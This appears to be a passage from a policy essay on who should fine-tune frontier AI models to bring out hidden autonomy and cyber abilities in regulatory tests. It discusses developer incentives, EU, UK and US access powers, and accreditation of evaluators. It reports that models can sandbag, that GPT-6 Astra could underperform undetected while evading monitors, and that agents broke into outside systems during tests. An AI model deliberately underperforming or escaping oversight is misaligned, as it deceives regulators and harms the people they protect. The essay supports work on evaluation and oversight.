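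Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the regulator starts out thinking that a model is as likely as not to have enough ability to pass the mark. A skilled trainer who tries hard fails to bring out that ability one time in ten, and a model without the ability always scores low. After a low score, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%.

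Now suppose there is a 25% chance that the developer holds back, and that it misses the ability 90% of the time when it does. The overall miss rate is then 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 30%, and the chance that a low-scoring model has the ability rises to about 23%. A less skilled outsider who always tried but also missed the ability 30% of the time would be just as useful to the regulator. The choice between them therefore depends on whether the developer's extra skill outweighs the doubt about its effort.

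That doubt is hard to remove, because a short training run or badly chosen practice tasks can leave much the same records as an honest failure. Even an honest team can produce a score that is too low. A team that gets a low score shortly before a launch has little reason to try another reward function, whereas an unexpectedly high score will make everyone look for a bug. If the team corrects only the errors that inflated the score, the final figure will be too low even though every correction was right.

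A developer has the most to gain from stopping fine-tuning early when its model scores just below the pass mark, such as 44% when the mark is 50%. A developer whose model scores 15% can train it as hard as the regulator likes with little risk of reaching the mark, and one whose model scores 90% would have trouble hiding the model's ability.

A high score is easier to believe, since reporting one goes against the developer's interest. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached Critical, the top level of cybersecurity capability in its own rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) then confirmed that the model had. This counts in favor of developers, but OpenAI could still sell the model once it had strengthened its safeguards. A company might be less forthcoming if the same finding kept its product off the market indefinitely.

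### Motives that pull the other way

Developers also have reasons to show that their models are capable. Customers pay for agents that can finish long jobs alone, and OpenAI introduced Astra as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. A company that tells customers its model can complete week-long projects, but reports weak autonomy to a regulator, will have to explain the discrepancy. But it can win customers with the ordinary model, good prompts and a good scaffold. It has no commercial reason to show what a specially fine-tuned copy could do if it doesn't plan to sell one.

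Liability gives a developer reasons both for and against testing thoroughly. If a model later causes serious harm, a court may ask why the developer's testing was so weak. However, a thorough test that found the danger would prove that the developer knew about it, so a cautious lawyer might prefer a less thorough one. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. That is little compared with the sales of a leading model.

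Reputation matters most when outsiders can check the developer's work. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model and publicly show that the developer was wrong to call it harmless. If the model is closed and has no fine-tuning service, only someone who stole the weights or an evaluator with special access could do that.

### What the Code of Practice requires

Developers who sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commit to "state of the art" elicitation under Appendix 3.2. The glossary defines that term as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. A developer therefore can't defend weak elicitation by showing that its competitors do no better.

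The Code lists the ability to operate autonomously as a possible source of risk, and loss of control as a risk that every signatory must consider. But the appendix's duty to match the elicitation abilities of likely misusers is hard to apply to an autonomy test, because there may be no misuser to match if the danger comes from the model itself. A developer could then argue that it only has to meet the appendix's other minimum standard, which is to test the model as it expects customers to use it, for example with the same tools. The general duty to minimise under-elicitation and sandbagging is a better basis for requiring fine-tuning, because it applies whether a person or the model causes the harm.

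Appendix 3.4 requires enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that might artificially lower the results. It also requires adequate time, and gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In the earlier example with 200 practice tasks, one pass of reinforcement learning took about 51 hours, so 20 business days (four weeks, or 672 hours) would allow about 13 passes, with no time left for debugging or the test. A developer could easily spend that long on an autonomy test and still under-elicit the model.

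Appendix 3.1 also requires the tests to be reproducible. A developer can show this by giving the EU's AI Office its evaluation code, data and elicitation techniques, which would help officials notice a weak test run. But the developer can choose another method instead, such as peer review.

### What companies have promised and done

Companies' own policies are vaguer. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, compared the leading developers' promises with their published test reports. He looked for tests of task-specific versions, which are copies that a company has trained to show how far a dangerous ability can go. He concluded that only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and that there was limited evidence that it was doing so. He added that some companies appeared to have specialised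 versions in-house and not to test those either. A commenter who had helped start this kind of testing in 2022 recalled warning colleagues that it would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it.

OpenAI's wording has become narrower over time. In the beta version of its framework, OpenAI justified its choice of risk categories partly on the grounds that fine-tuning "may better elicit model capabilities". The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do "if the weights will be released". For other models, OpenAI promises to use the most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds. It treats letting customers fine-tune a model as a change that may require a new assessment.

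OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian law and the EU Code, does not name fine-tuning as a way to bring out a model's abilities. OpenAI says it treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, and adds "appropriate safety margins". Without a figure for those margins, an outsider can't tell whether they would cover the gap between 44% and 57% in the earlier example.

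The 2025 framework treats fine-tuning as something attackers do, so it is relevant there only if attackers can access the weights. But sandbagging is a reason to fine-tune closed models too. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI lists two possible responses to sandbagging, either using elicitation that overcomes it or assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. Fine-tuning is an obvious candidate for the first. The safety overview at the start of the Astra card describes jailbreak tests, alignment tests and monitoring, but doesn't mention a copy fine-tuned for dangerous tasks.

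Other companies have promised less than Adler wanted. In the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised at least basic fine-tuning so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and refuses less. Google DeepMind promised suitable scaffolding and other augmentations in its 2025 framework. Neither promise is the same as training a model on the tasks that worry the regulator.

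Developers' published practice was uneven even on the easier task of removing refusals. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI had reported results for its o1 model both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions without explaining how often they still refused. Google had reported dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place, although customers could fine-tune that model on any data they liked. These models are now old, but a regulator learns least from a test of the unmodified model in cases like Google's.

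Autonomy gets even less attention than weapons or hacking, and OpenAI's frameworks set no pass mark for it. The beta framework tracked "model autonomy" as a risk category. The 2025 version kept only one part of this, AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research), as a tracked category with thresholds. It moved long-range autonomy and the ability to survive and replicate without help to a list of subjects for research. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for loss of control. A model in the highest tier can work alone for extended periods and outperform the best human experts on most complex projects. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts on self-improvement.

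OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in the family High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but below High for self-improvement. A regulator would most want to check the self-improvement rating, because self-improvement is the tracked category closest to autonomy.

Vague promises are common across the industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with frontier safety policies, and Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Some commitments had weakened between versions without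 a clear justification. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. But a regulator that wants developers to fine-tune their models will have to require it in the rule, because it can't rely on the companies' policies.

### How OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss

The gpt-oss study is the fullest public account of a developer trying to make its own model dangerous, and the best evidence that a developer can do this seriously. Wallace and colleagues tested whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss-120b up to OpenAI's High level, one below Critical. A model at that level could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, or remove the bottlenecks that limit large-scale cyberattacks.

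They imagined an attacker with expert staff, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. This budget was generous, because the whole original training run took 2.1 million processor-hours, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

The first step was to remove the model's refusals. An extra round of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its scores on general tests.

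For biology, the team then trained the model to use a web browser while it worked through public and internal sets of questions. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team used o3 to insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained the model to find them. The final copy beat o3 by one point on one of four main tests and did worse on the other three. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in procedures. Most of its improvement came from the browser and from no longer refusing.

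For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with a command line and a browser. They used a separate set of challenges to decide when to stop and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also blocked websites that contained solutions. The fine-tuned copy did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. It did not use the browser in 74% of its attempts, and browsing produced useful information in only 4%.

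Other methods did little better. Imitation training and letting the model choose the best of several possible next steps each added at most four percentage points. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them at least once.

### What the study can't settle about autonomy

The study tested biology and hacking skills, not general autonomy. OpenAI left out self-improvement because the model was not close to the High level and because OpenAI thought a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to raise the relevant agentic abilities much. That forecast may well have been right, since the model scored below o3 and o4-mini on software and research tasks, but it came from the company that wanted to release the model. A regulatory autonomy test would need someone to do the fine-tuning and measure its effect.

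The hacking results come closest to testing autonomy, but they are ambiguous. Most of the failures the team saw had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged time limits, made mistakes with its tools, and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Training on long, varied tasks might fix some of these habits. Wallace and colleagues argue that the model had already had extensive training of that kind, so more hacking practice was unlikely to help much. Both explanations fit the result, and deciding between them would require another training run.

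The longest tests couldn't show whether fine-tuning helped. OpenAI built five simulated networks in which the model had to chain together several steps of an attack, and no model solved any of them without hints. If every score is zero, fine-tuning could improve a model considerably and the developer could still truthfully report that it made no difference to the scores. An autonomy test therefore needs some tasks that the model can nearly do.

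The team acknowledged that it might have missed some of the model's ability for other reasons, including small training sets and simple scaffolds. But it compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with other companies' open models that it had not fine-tuned, which worked against OpenAI's interest by making gpt-oss look more dangerous.

OpenAI also had an unusually good reason to be thorough, because it was about to release the weights publicly and outsiders could then try to disprove its findings. The study is therefore weaker evidence of how hard a developer would work on a closed model.

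### What outside reviewers changed

Three outside reviewers examined the method: METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They read an early draft of the paper and had a one-hour question session with the team. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent.

Some of these changes improved the training itself. METR (2025) asked for practice data closer to ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, and OpenAI added the exercises with planted mistakes. OpenAI also reported refusals separately from failures of ability. Even a developer with the best tools may benefit from an outsider who asks for better practice data.

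The reviewers had less influence over the standard for judging the result. ProtocolQA was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert level. The reviewers urgently recommended that OpenAI stop using it for the thresholds, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying that the test measured something the others didn't. That is a reasonable answer, and o3 also fell short of experts on a new troubleshooting test that OpenAI created for the study. But keeping ProtocolQA made a High rating less likely, and OpenAI made that decision itself.

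METR also asked for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI first described a holistic process, and later told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore know that the fine-tuned copy was below the High threshold, but not how far below. In a regulatory test, the regulator would solve this problem by setting the pass mark, but the developer might still put too little effort into fine-tuning.

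OpenAI also set the limits of the review. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, or what a better-funded group could do with them, such as a biology company that retrained the model heavily and published the result. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR's table shows eight.

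SecureBio reviewed the method and also ran its own tests of the fine-tuned copy, and the results support OpenAI's scores. It found that the copy generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a leading Chinese open model that had not been fine-tuned for the comparison, but was less reliable and thorough than o3.

### What drug trials suggest about sponsors

Medical researchers have measured how results differ when a product's seller pays for the test. Lundh and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers on company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach an overall conclusion in its favour (1.19 to 1.51). So if 50 out of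 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 company-funded studies would.

The company-funded studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and better on keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment. The difference in results may come from choices that these checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one. An AI developer that chooses the practice tasks, the reward and the stopping point has similar freedom, and every step could still look correct.

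The figure of 1.27 is not a reliable estimate for AI. Companies may fund the more promising drugs, in which case part of the difference isn't bias. The incentives also differ. A drug company has to show that its product does something, which takes work, while an AI developer facing a threshold has to show that its model can't do something, which is easier if the developer does less work. The bias could therefore be larger for AI. Despite the risk of bias in drug trials, regulators rely mostly on trials that companies pay for, and examine the data themselves.

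AI models are also much easier to retest than drugs. A second drug trial needs new patients and often takes years, but another team could fine-tune a copy of the same weights within weeks. A regulator could have other teams repeat some of the developers' runs and measure how far the developers' scores fall short, instead of estimating the shortfall from evidence in medicine.

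## Fine-tuning by a government institute

A government institute doesn't sell the models it tests, so it loses no revenue if a model scores above the pass mark. The main reason for distrusting a developer's low score therefore doesn't apply to an institute's. But an institute can't fine-tune a closed model without access to it. A public body has a legal right to demand that access in the European Union, but needs the developer's consent in Britain and the United States.

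### What the European Commission can demand

Since August 2, 2026, Article 92 of the AI Act has let the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can do this if a developer's answers to its questions aren't enough to tell whether the developer complies with the Act. It can also investigate EU-wide risks from a model in the "systemic risk" class, particularly after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel.

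The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer about the developer's internal tests and safeguards before requesting access. The request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. According to Mondaq, a developer that obstructs an evaluation can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Article 92 describes the access itself in a few words, as access through APIs (interfaces for other programs) "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission filled in the details in its implementing regulation of July 2026. Under Article 2, the access may include:

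- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during interaction with the model
- "internal access", up to and beyond every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

Developers must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. The Commission must specify the technical means and conditions in its decision and may set minimum speed and throughput requirements.

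Reinforcement learning depends heavily on throughput. In the earlier example with 200 practice tasks, one pass took about 51 hours with 500 practice environments running at once. If the developer's interface could serve only 50 environments at a time, the same pass would take 512 hours, or about three weeks.

### Whether the right covers fine-tuning

Neither article mentions fine-tuning. The phrase about modifying the system's state probably refers to things that change while the model is running, such as its internal signals or the stored conversation, and not to fine-tuning, which changes the weights before that interaction begins.

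Employee-level access is a better basis. A developer's engineers fine-tune models as part of their job, so the Commission could ask for the same training tools. If it received a copy of the weights, it could also train the model on its own computers. A developer that offered only a prompting interface might leave a serious constraint in place, since Che and colleagues found that prompting alone can miss nearly all of a model's hidden knowledge.

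A developer could object that an implementing regulation can only add detail to the Act, not create new powers. Article 92 doesn't mention weights, so a court might have to decide whether they count as "further appropriate technical means and tools". The Commission would have a good chance of winning, because that wording is broad and expressly includes source code, which companies also guard closely.

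The developer could also argue that Article 92 covers only the model it sells, and that a fine-tuned copy is a different model. This objection is fair if the training teaches new skills, but much weaker if the Commission suspects sandbagging, because training the copy is then a way to find out what the original can do. The AI Act also defines systemic risk to include "reasonably foreseeable negative effects". If customers can fine-tune a model, the Commission can reasonably examine what it could do after they have fine-tuned it.

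The access must also be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so the Commission would have to explain why prompting isn't enough. Evidence that the model can sandbag would be a good reason, as would a score just below a threshold.

The Commission can therefore probably require fine-tuning access when an evaluation needs it, but its decision should explicitly request fine-tuning. A developer asked only for "API access" could comply by providing an interface that has no training function. The decision should also state the training method, the number of runs and the throughput.

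Even a well-drafted decision might not secure the developer's help. Article 2 requires the developer to provide access, but it doesn't expressly require the company's engineers to run the training or repair failed runs. The Commission could end up with the weights and the training software but nobody who knows how to use them well.

### An investigative power

The AI Office can't use Article 92 just because a company is about to release a model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could therefore argue that the AI Office has no right to evaluate a model before its release, which is when a regulator would want the result of an autonomy test.

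The AI Office might get closer to routine testing by investigating every leading model as soon as it goes on sale. Its power to investigate systemic risks is conceivably broad enough to allow this. But the office would have to consult the board and give reasons each time, and customers would already be using the model during the weeks of training and testing.

A high autonomy score would not by itself violate the Act. The Commission can require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market even before it opens formal proceedings, but only if it makes a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act. A developer that had found strong autonomy in its own tests, reported it and reduced the risks might not have infringed the Act.

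### Enforcement since August 2026

Before these powers took effect, the Commission had to rely on offers from developers. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not produced a similar offer.

The AI Office began with written questions. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to August 24, 2026, while Mondaq gives August 29. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents model developers in dealings with the AI Office, so he may have learned the date directly. Some requests concerned security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that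 had not published summaries of their training data.

The questions about external evaluations could eventually lead to fine-tuning, because the AI Office may have grounds to run its own evaluation if a developer can't show that anyone tested its model properly.

The Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents that summer in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), the Commission sent each company two requests and received the replies on November 24.

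Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". Apparently, the Commission had not yet used Article 92 to demand access to a model in either case, and so had not fine-tuned one under that power.

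### Britain's access by consent

Britain's AISI often gets models before their release, and the Commission may have no right to demand such early access. But AISI relies on voluntary agreements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI can't compel a company to share a model, and that giving it that power would take legislation.

In September 2026, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had made the model available only to a set of American organisations. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

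Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before its partners received the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before Politico's story.

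The White House dropped its request in October, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported, citing a Telegraph story of October 11. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That month Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported.

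A 17-day delay would do more damage to fine-tuning than to ordinary testing. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, as adequate for most evaluations. If the delay came out of that period, 11 days would remain. At 51 hours per pass, the institute could then complete about five passes of reinforcement learning instead of 13. A dispute between two governments over who should go first could therefore lower the score.

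AISI needs a company's consent to get access to a model, so the company can let AISI prompt the model but refuse to let it train the model. AISI can't fine the company for refusing. AISI's general list of elicitation methods includes fine-tuning, but that doesn't show that any developer has let it fine-tune a closed model. In the auditing game with FAR.AI and Anthropic, the models came from Meta and had public weights.

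### The American agreements

AISI's American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. In 2026 the Trump administration, which prefers the term "super intelligence", renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements that let CAISI evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release, including in classified settings. NIST added that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements, according to Tom's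 Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

Removing the safeguards keeps refusals from lowering the score, but it doesn't replace fine-tuning. NIST's announcement mentions neither weights nor fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the centre may train a closed model or has ever done so.

An autonomy test would also go beyond the centre's stated priorities. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's mission as working through voluntary agreements and concentrating on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre could still test autonomy as part of cybersecurity, since a long attack on a network requires it, but that test would not cover a model that works alone for weeks on ordinary research or business tasks.

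President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, added another voluntary process, also limited to cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works. Security agencies use secret benchmarks to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the government asks for up to 30 days of access to it before the developer releases it to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, helps set the standard and decides which models meet it.

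Thirty days could be enough for some fine-tuning, if the government had permission and a team ready. Outsiders can't tell whether it has either. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government finished its testing framework in August but had still not published it in September.

Congress could give the government a right to model weights, so that access no longer depends on the developer's consent. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would do this for the Department of Energy, but WKNO's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) noted in October that Congress had passed no law broadly regulating AI. The centre itself had no permanent legal standing in May because none of the bills to establish it in law had passed.

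### Open-weight models

A government needs no permission beyond the model's licence to fine-tune a model with public weights. As Just Security notes, users can inspect such models, fine-tune them and run them on their own hardware.

The British and American institutes have already tested such models together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026, with the weights due by July 27. In one exercise, the model had to carry out a long attack on a simulated company network. According to TechInformed, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, and 28.5 for the leading American models. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it and gave it initial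 network access.

Such a partial score is a useful starting point for fine-tuning. An institute could train the model on similar attacks and test whether it got past step 17. The institute would then learn what a capable outsider could do with the same public weights.

The result would come too late to prevent the release, but a regulator could still restrict companies that sell or use the model, or warn the people who defend the networks it could attack.

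Open-weight models also let an institute measure its own skill at fine-tuning. OpenAI published scores for copies of gpt-oss that it fine-tuned for biology and hacking. An institute could train the same model within the same budget, run the same tests where they are available, and compare the results. If its copy scored ten points lower, it would have evidence that its methods fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and it could improve them before testing a closed model. A good result would be less conclusive, because a method that works on gpt-oss may work badly on a newer model with a different design.

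### Staff, computers and money

The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. AISI's budget is therefore roughly $80 million a year.

OpenAI's gpt-oss study assumed an attacker with at least $1 million for computing. If the American centre spent that much on each model, ten models would use up its whole budget, including the money for salaries. The same work would take about an eighth of AISI's budget. Today's leading closed models may also cost more to fine-tune than gpt-oss-120b, particularly on tasks that last for days.

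A law could require the developer to supply the computing time. The Commission's power to set minimum throughput may partly do this, since the developer has to provide access that meets the minimum. Without such a rule, an institute that trains the model through the developer's interface might have to rely on donated capacity, and the developer could influence the score by donating too little.

A shortage of skilled staff is harder to make up for. AISI pays less than private companies, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical people into government. AISI also built Inspect, an open-source testing framework that several other national institutes use, so a new institute doesn't have to write its testing software from scratch. The institute would still need people who can tell whether a reinforcement learning run has failed because of the model, the reward or a software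 fault.

The American centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job four days after starting, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. He had given up his Anthropic equity to take the post. His successor resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent director. A strict rule against hiring former company staff would leave an institute less open to suspicion, but it would also exclude many of the people who know how to do this work.

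The EU's AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation, according to Mätzler. The adviser could help specify the training, but running it would take a team of engineers.

### Governments' own interests

A government institute does not profit from a model's sales, but its government may still want a particular result. If the leading developers are domestic companies, a restrictive verdict could reduce the country's exports, tax revenue and technological influence. The American centre's mission includes representing US interests abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The centre may therefore find it awkward to report that an American model should face restrictions, because foreign regulators could use the finding.

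The same mission includes assessing "adversary" systems for security flaws and foreign influence. An institute could favour domestic models by fine-tuning foreign models harder, without falsifying anything. Suppose it gave a domestic model the brief training that produced 44% in the earlier example, and an equally capable foreign model the longer training that produced 57%. With a pass mark of 50%, it would restrict only the foreign model. An institute should therefore use the same training budget and stopping rule for every model, and publish both.

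The Commission faces different pressures, because the best-known companies it oversees are American. It may be less reluctant to restrict them, but President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and formal proceedings could worsen that dispute. The Commission might test a model leniently to avoid a trade conflict, or harshly to protect European competitors, and nobody could detect either motive from the score.

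An intelligence service might want to keep a copy of a model trained to break into networks after the test is over, because the copy could be valuable to it. The public descriptions of these programmes don't show that any agency has done this. But a law that gives a security agency a fine-tuned copy should let someone outside the agency check that the agency deletes it.

Secrecy makes all these biases harder to detect. In June 2026, administration officials told the American centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also had it remove its May announcement of the three agreements. By November, AP reported, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to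 move to White House* describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials there, which a White House official attributed to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The arrangement might bring the centre more money and influence, but it would also bring its staff closer to politicians who want American companies to lead the field.

A government can also be in a dispute with the company it is testing. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. There is no sign that the dispute affected any test of Anthropic's models. But if an autonomy score could keep a product off the market, officials in such a dispute would have a reason to ask the institute to keep training the model until it failed. The developer would need the right to see how the institute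 had trained its model and to appeal.

An institute that depends on developers' consent has an incentive to fine-tune their models too lightly. If AISI trained a model unusually hard and the score kept it off the market, the developer could decline to send the next one. Developers don't always want a weak tester. OpenAI, for example, publicly called for the American centre to receive more resources and responsibilities. However, the centre's agreements are voluntary, and OpenAI may have preferred it to security agencies that could delay a release. A legal right of access would protect an institute from losing the next model, but not from pressure by its own government.

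## Fine-tuning by an accredited third party

A private evaluator has no model to sell or trade policy to protect, so it lacks the most obvious reasons developers and governments have for wanting a particular score. But most evaluators are small, they can test a closed model only if its developer gives them access, and few have had the chance to train one. Accreditation is meant to make up for some of these weaknesses.

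Other industries have long relied on private inspectors. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recommends TÜV as a model for AI. But boiler owners had reason to want strict inspectors, since a faulty boiler could explode on their own premises. A developer facing an autonomy threshold may lose its product if the inspector is strict, so an AI scheme has to guard more carefully against lenient inspectors.

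### What a public body would have to certify

An accredited evaluator would have to be good at training models, keep them secure, and be independent of the companies it tests. Training skill is the hardest of these to judge from a CV. Appendix 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives examples of suitable qualifications for an evaluation team, including a relevant PhD, having designed a widely used evaluation method, and three years' work in the field. Someone could have all of these without having run reinforcement learning on a large model.

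A practical exam would be more informative. The public body could give each candidate a password-locked model like those of Greenblatt and colleagues, whose full ability the examiners know, and ask the candidate to recover it by fine-tuning. If the model scores s₀ without the password and s₁ with it, and the candidate's fine-tuned copy scores s, the share recovered is

(s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀).

Suppose a model scores 20% when locked and 60% when unlocked, and the candidate's training raises the locked model's score to 52%. The candidate has recovered 32 of the 40 hidden points, or 80%. A result well above 100% may mean the candidate is teaching the model new skills. The examiners could also include a model with nothing hidden, without telling candidates which one it is, and measure how much each candidate's training raises its score.

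Passing the exam would show only that an evaluator meets a minimum standard, because artificial locks may be unusually easy to undo. The exam would also need new models every year or so, since training methods change quickly.

The security requirements depend on whether the evaluator holds the model's weights. An evaluator that trains the model through the developer's interface has to protect its access keys and contain the practice environments, but it doesn't need premises secure enough for the weights. Accreditation could therefore have separate grades for the two kinds of work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose an accreditation programme with tiers and specialist endorsements, which would suit separate grades well. They also expect evaluators to subcontract work they can't do themselves. For example, a biosecurity group could write the tasks and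 hire a specialist company to train the model.

### Which schemes exist

No public body appears to have accredited anyone to fine-tune models for a regulatory test. The closest thing in use is AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. It sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), several evaluators have adopted it and answer its questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest.

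AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. If an autonomy test needs fine-tuning, access without fine-tuning would presumably be insufficient. The standard also bars payment that depends on the result. But it includes no check of the evaluator's skill at training models, and evaluators report on their own conditions.

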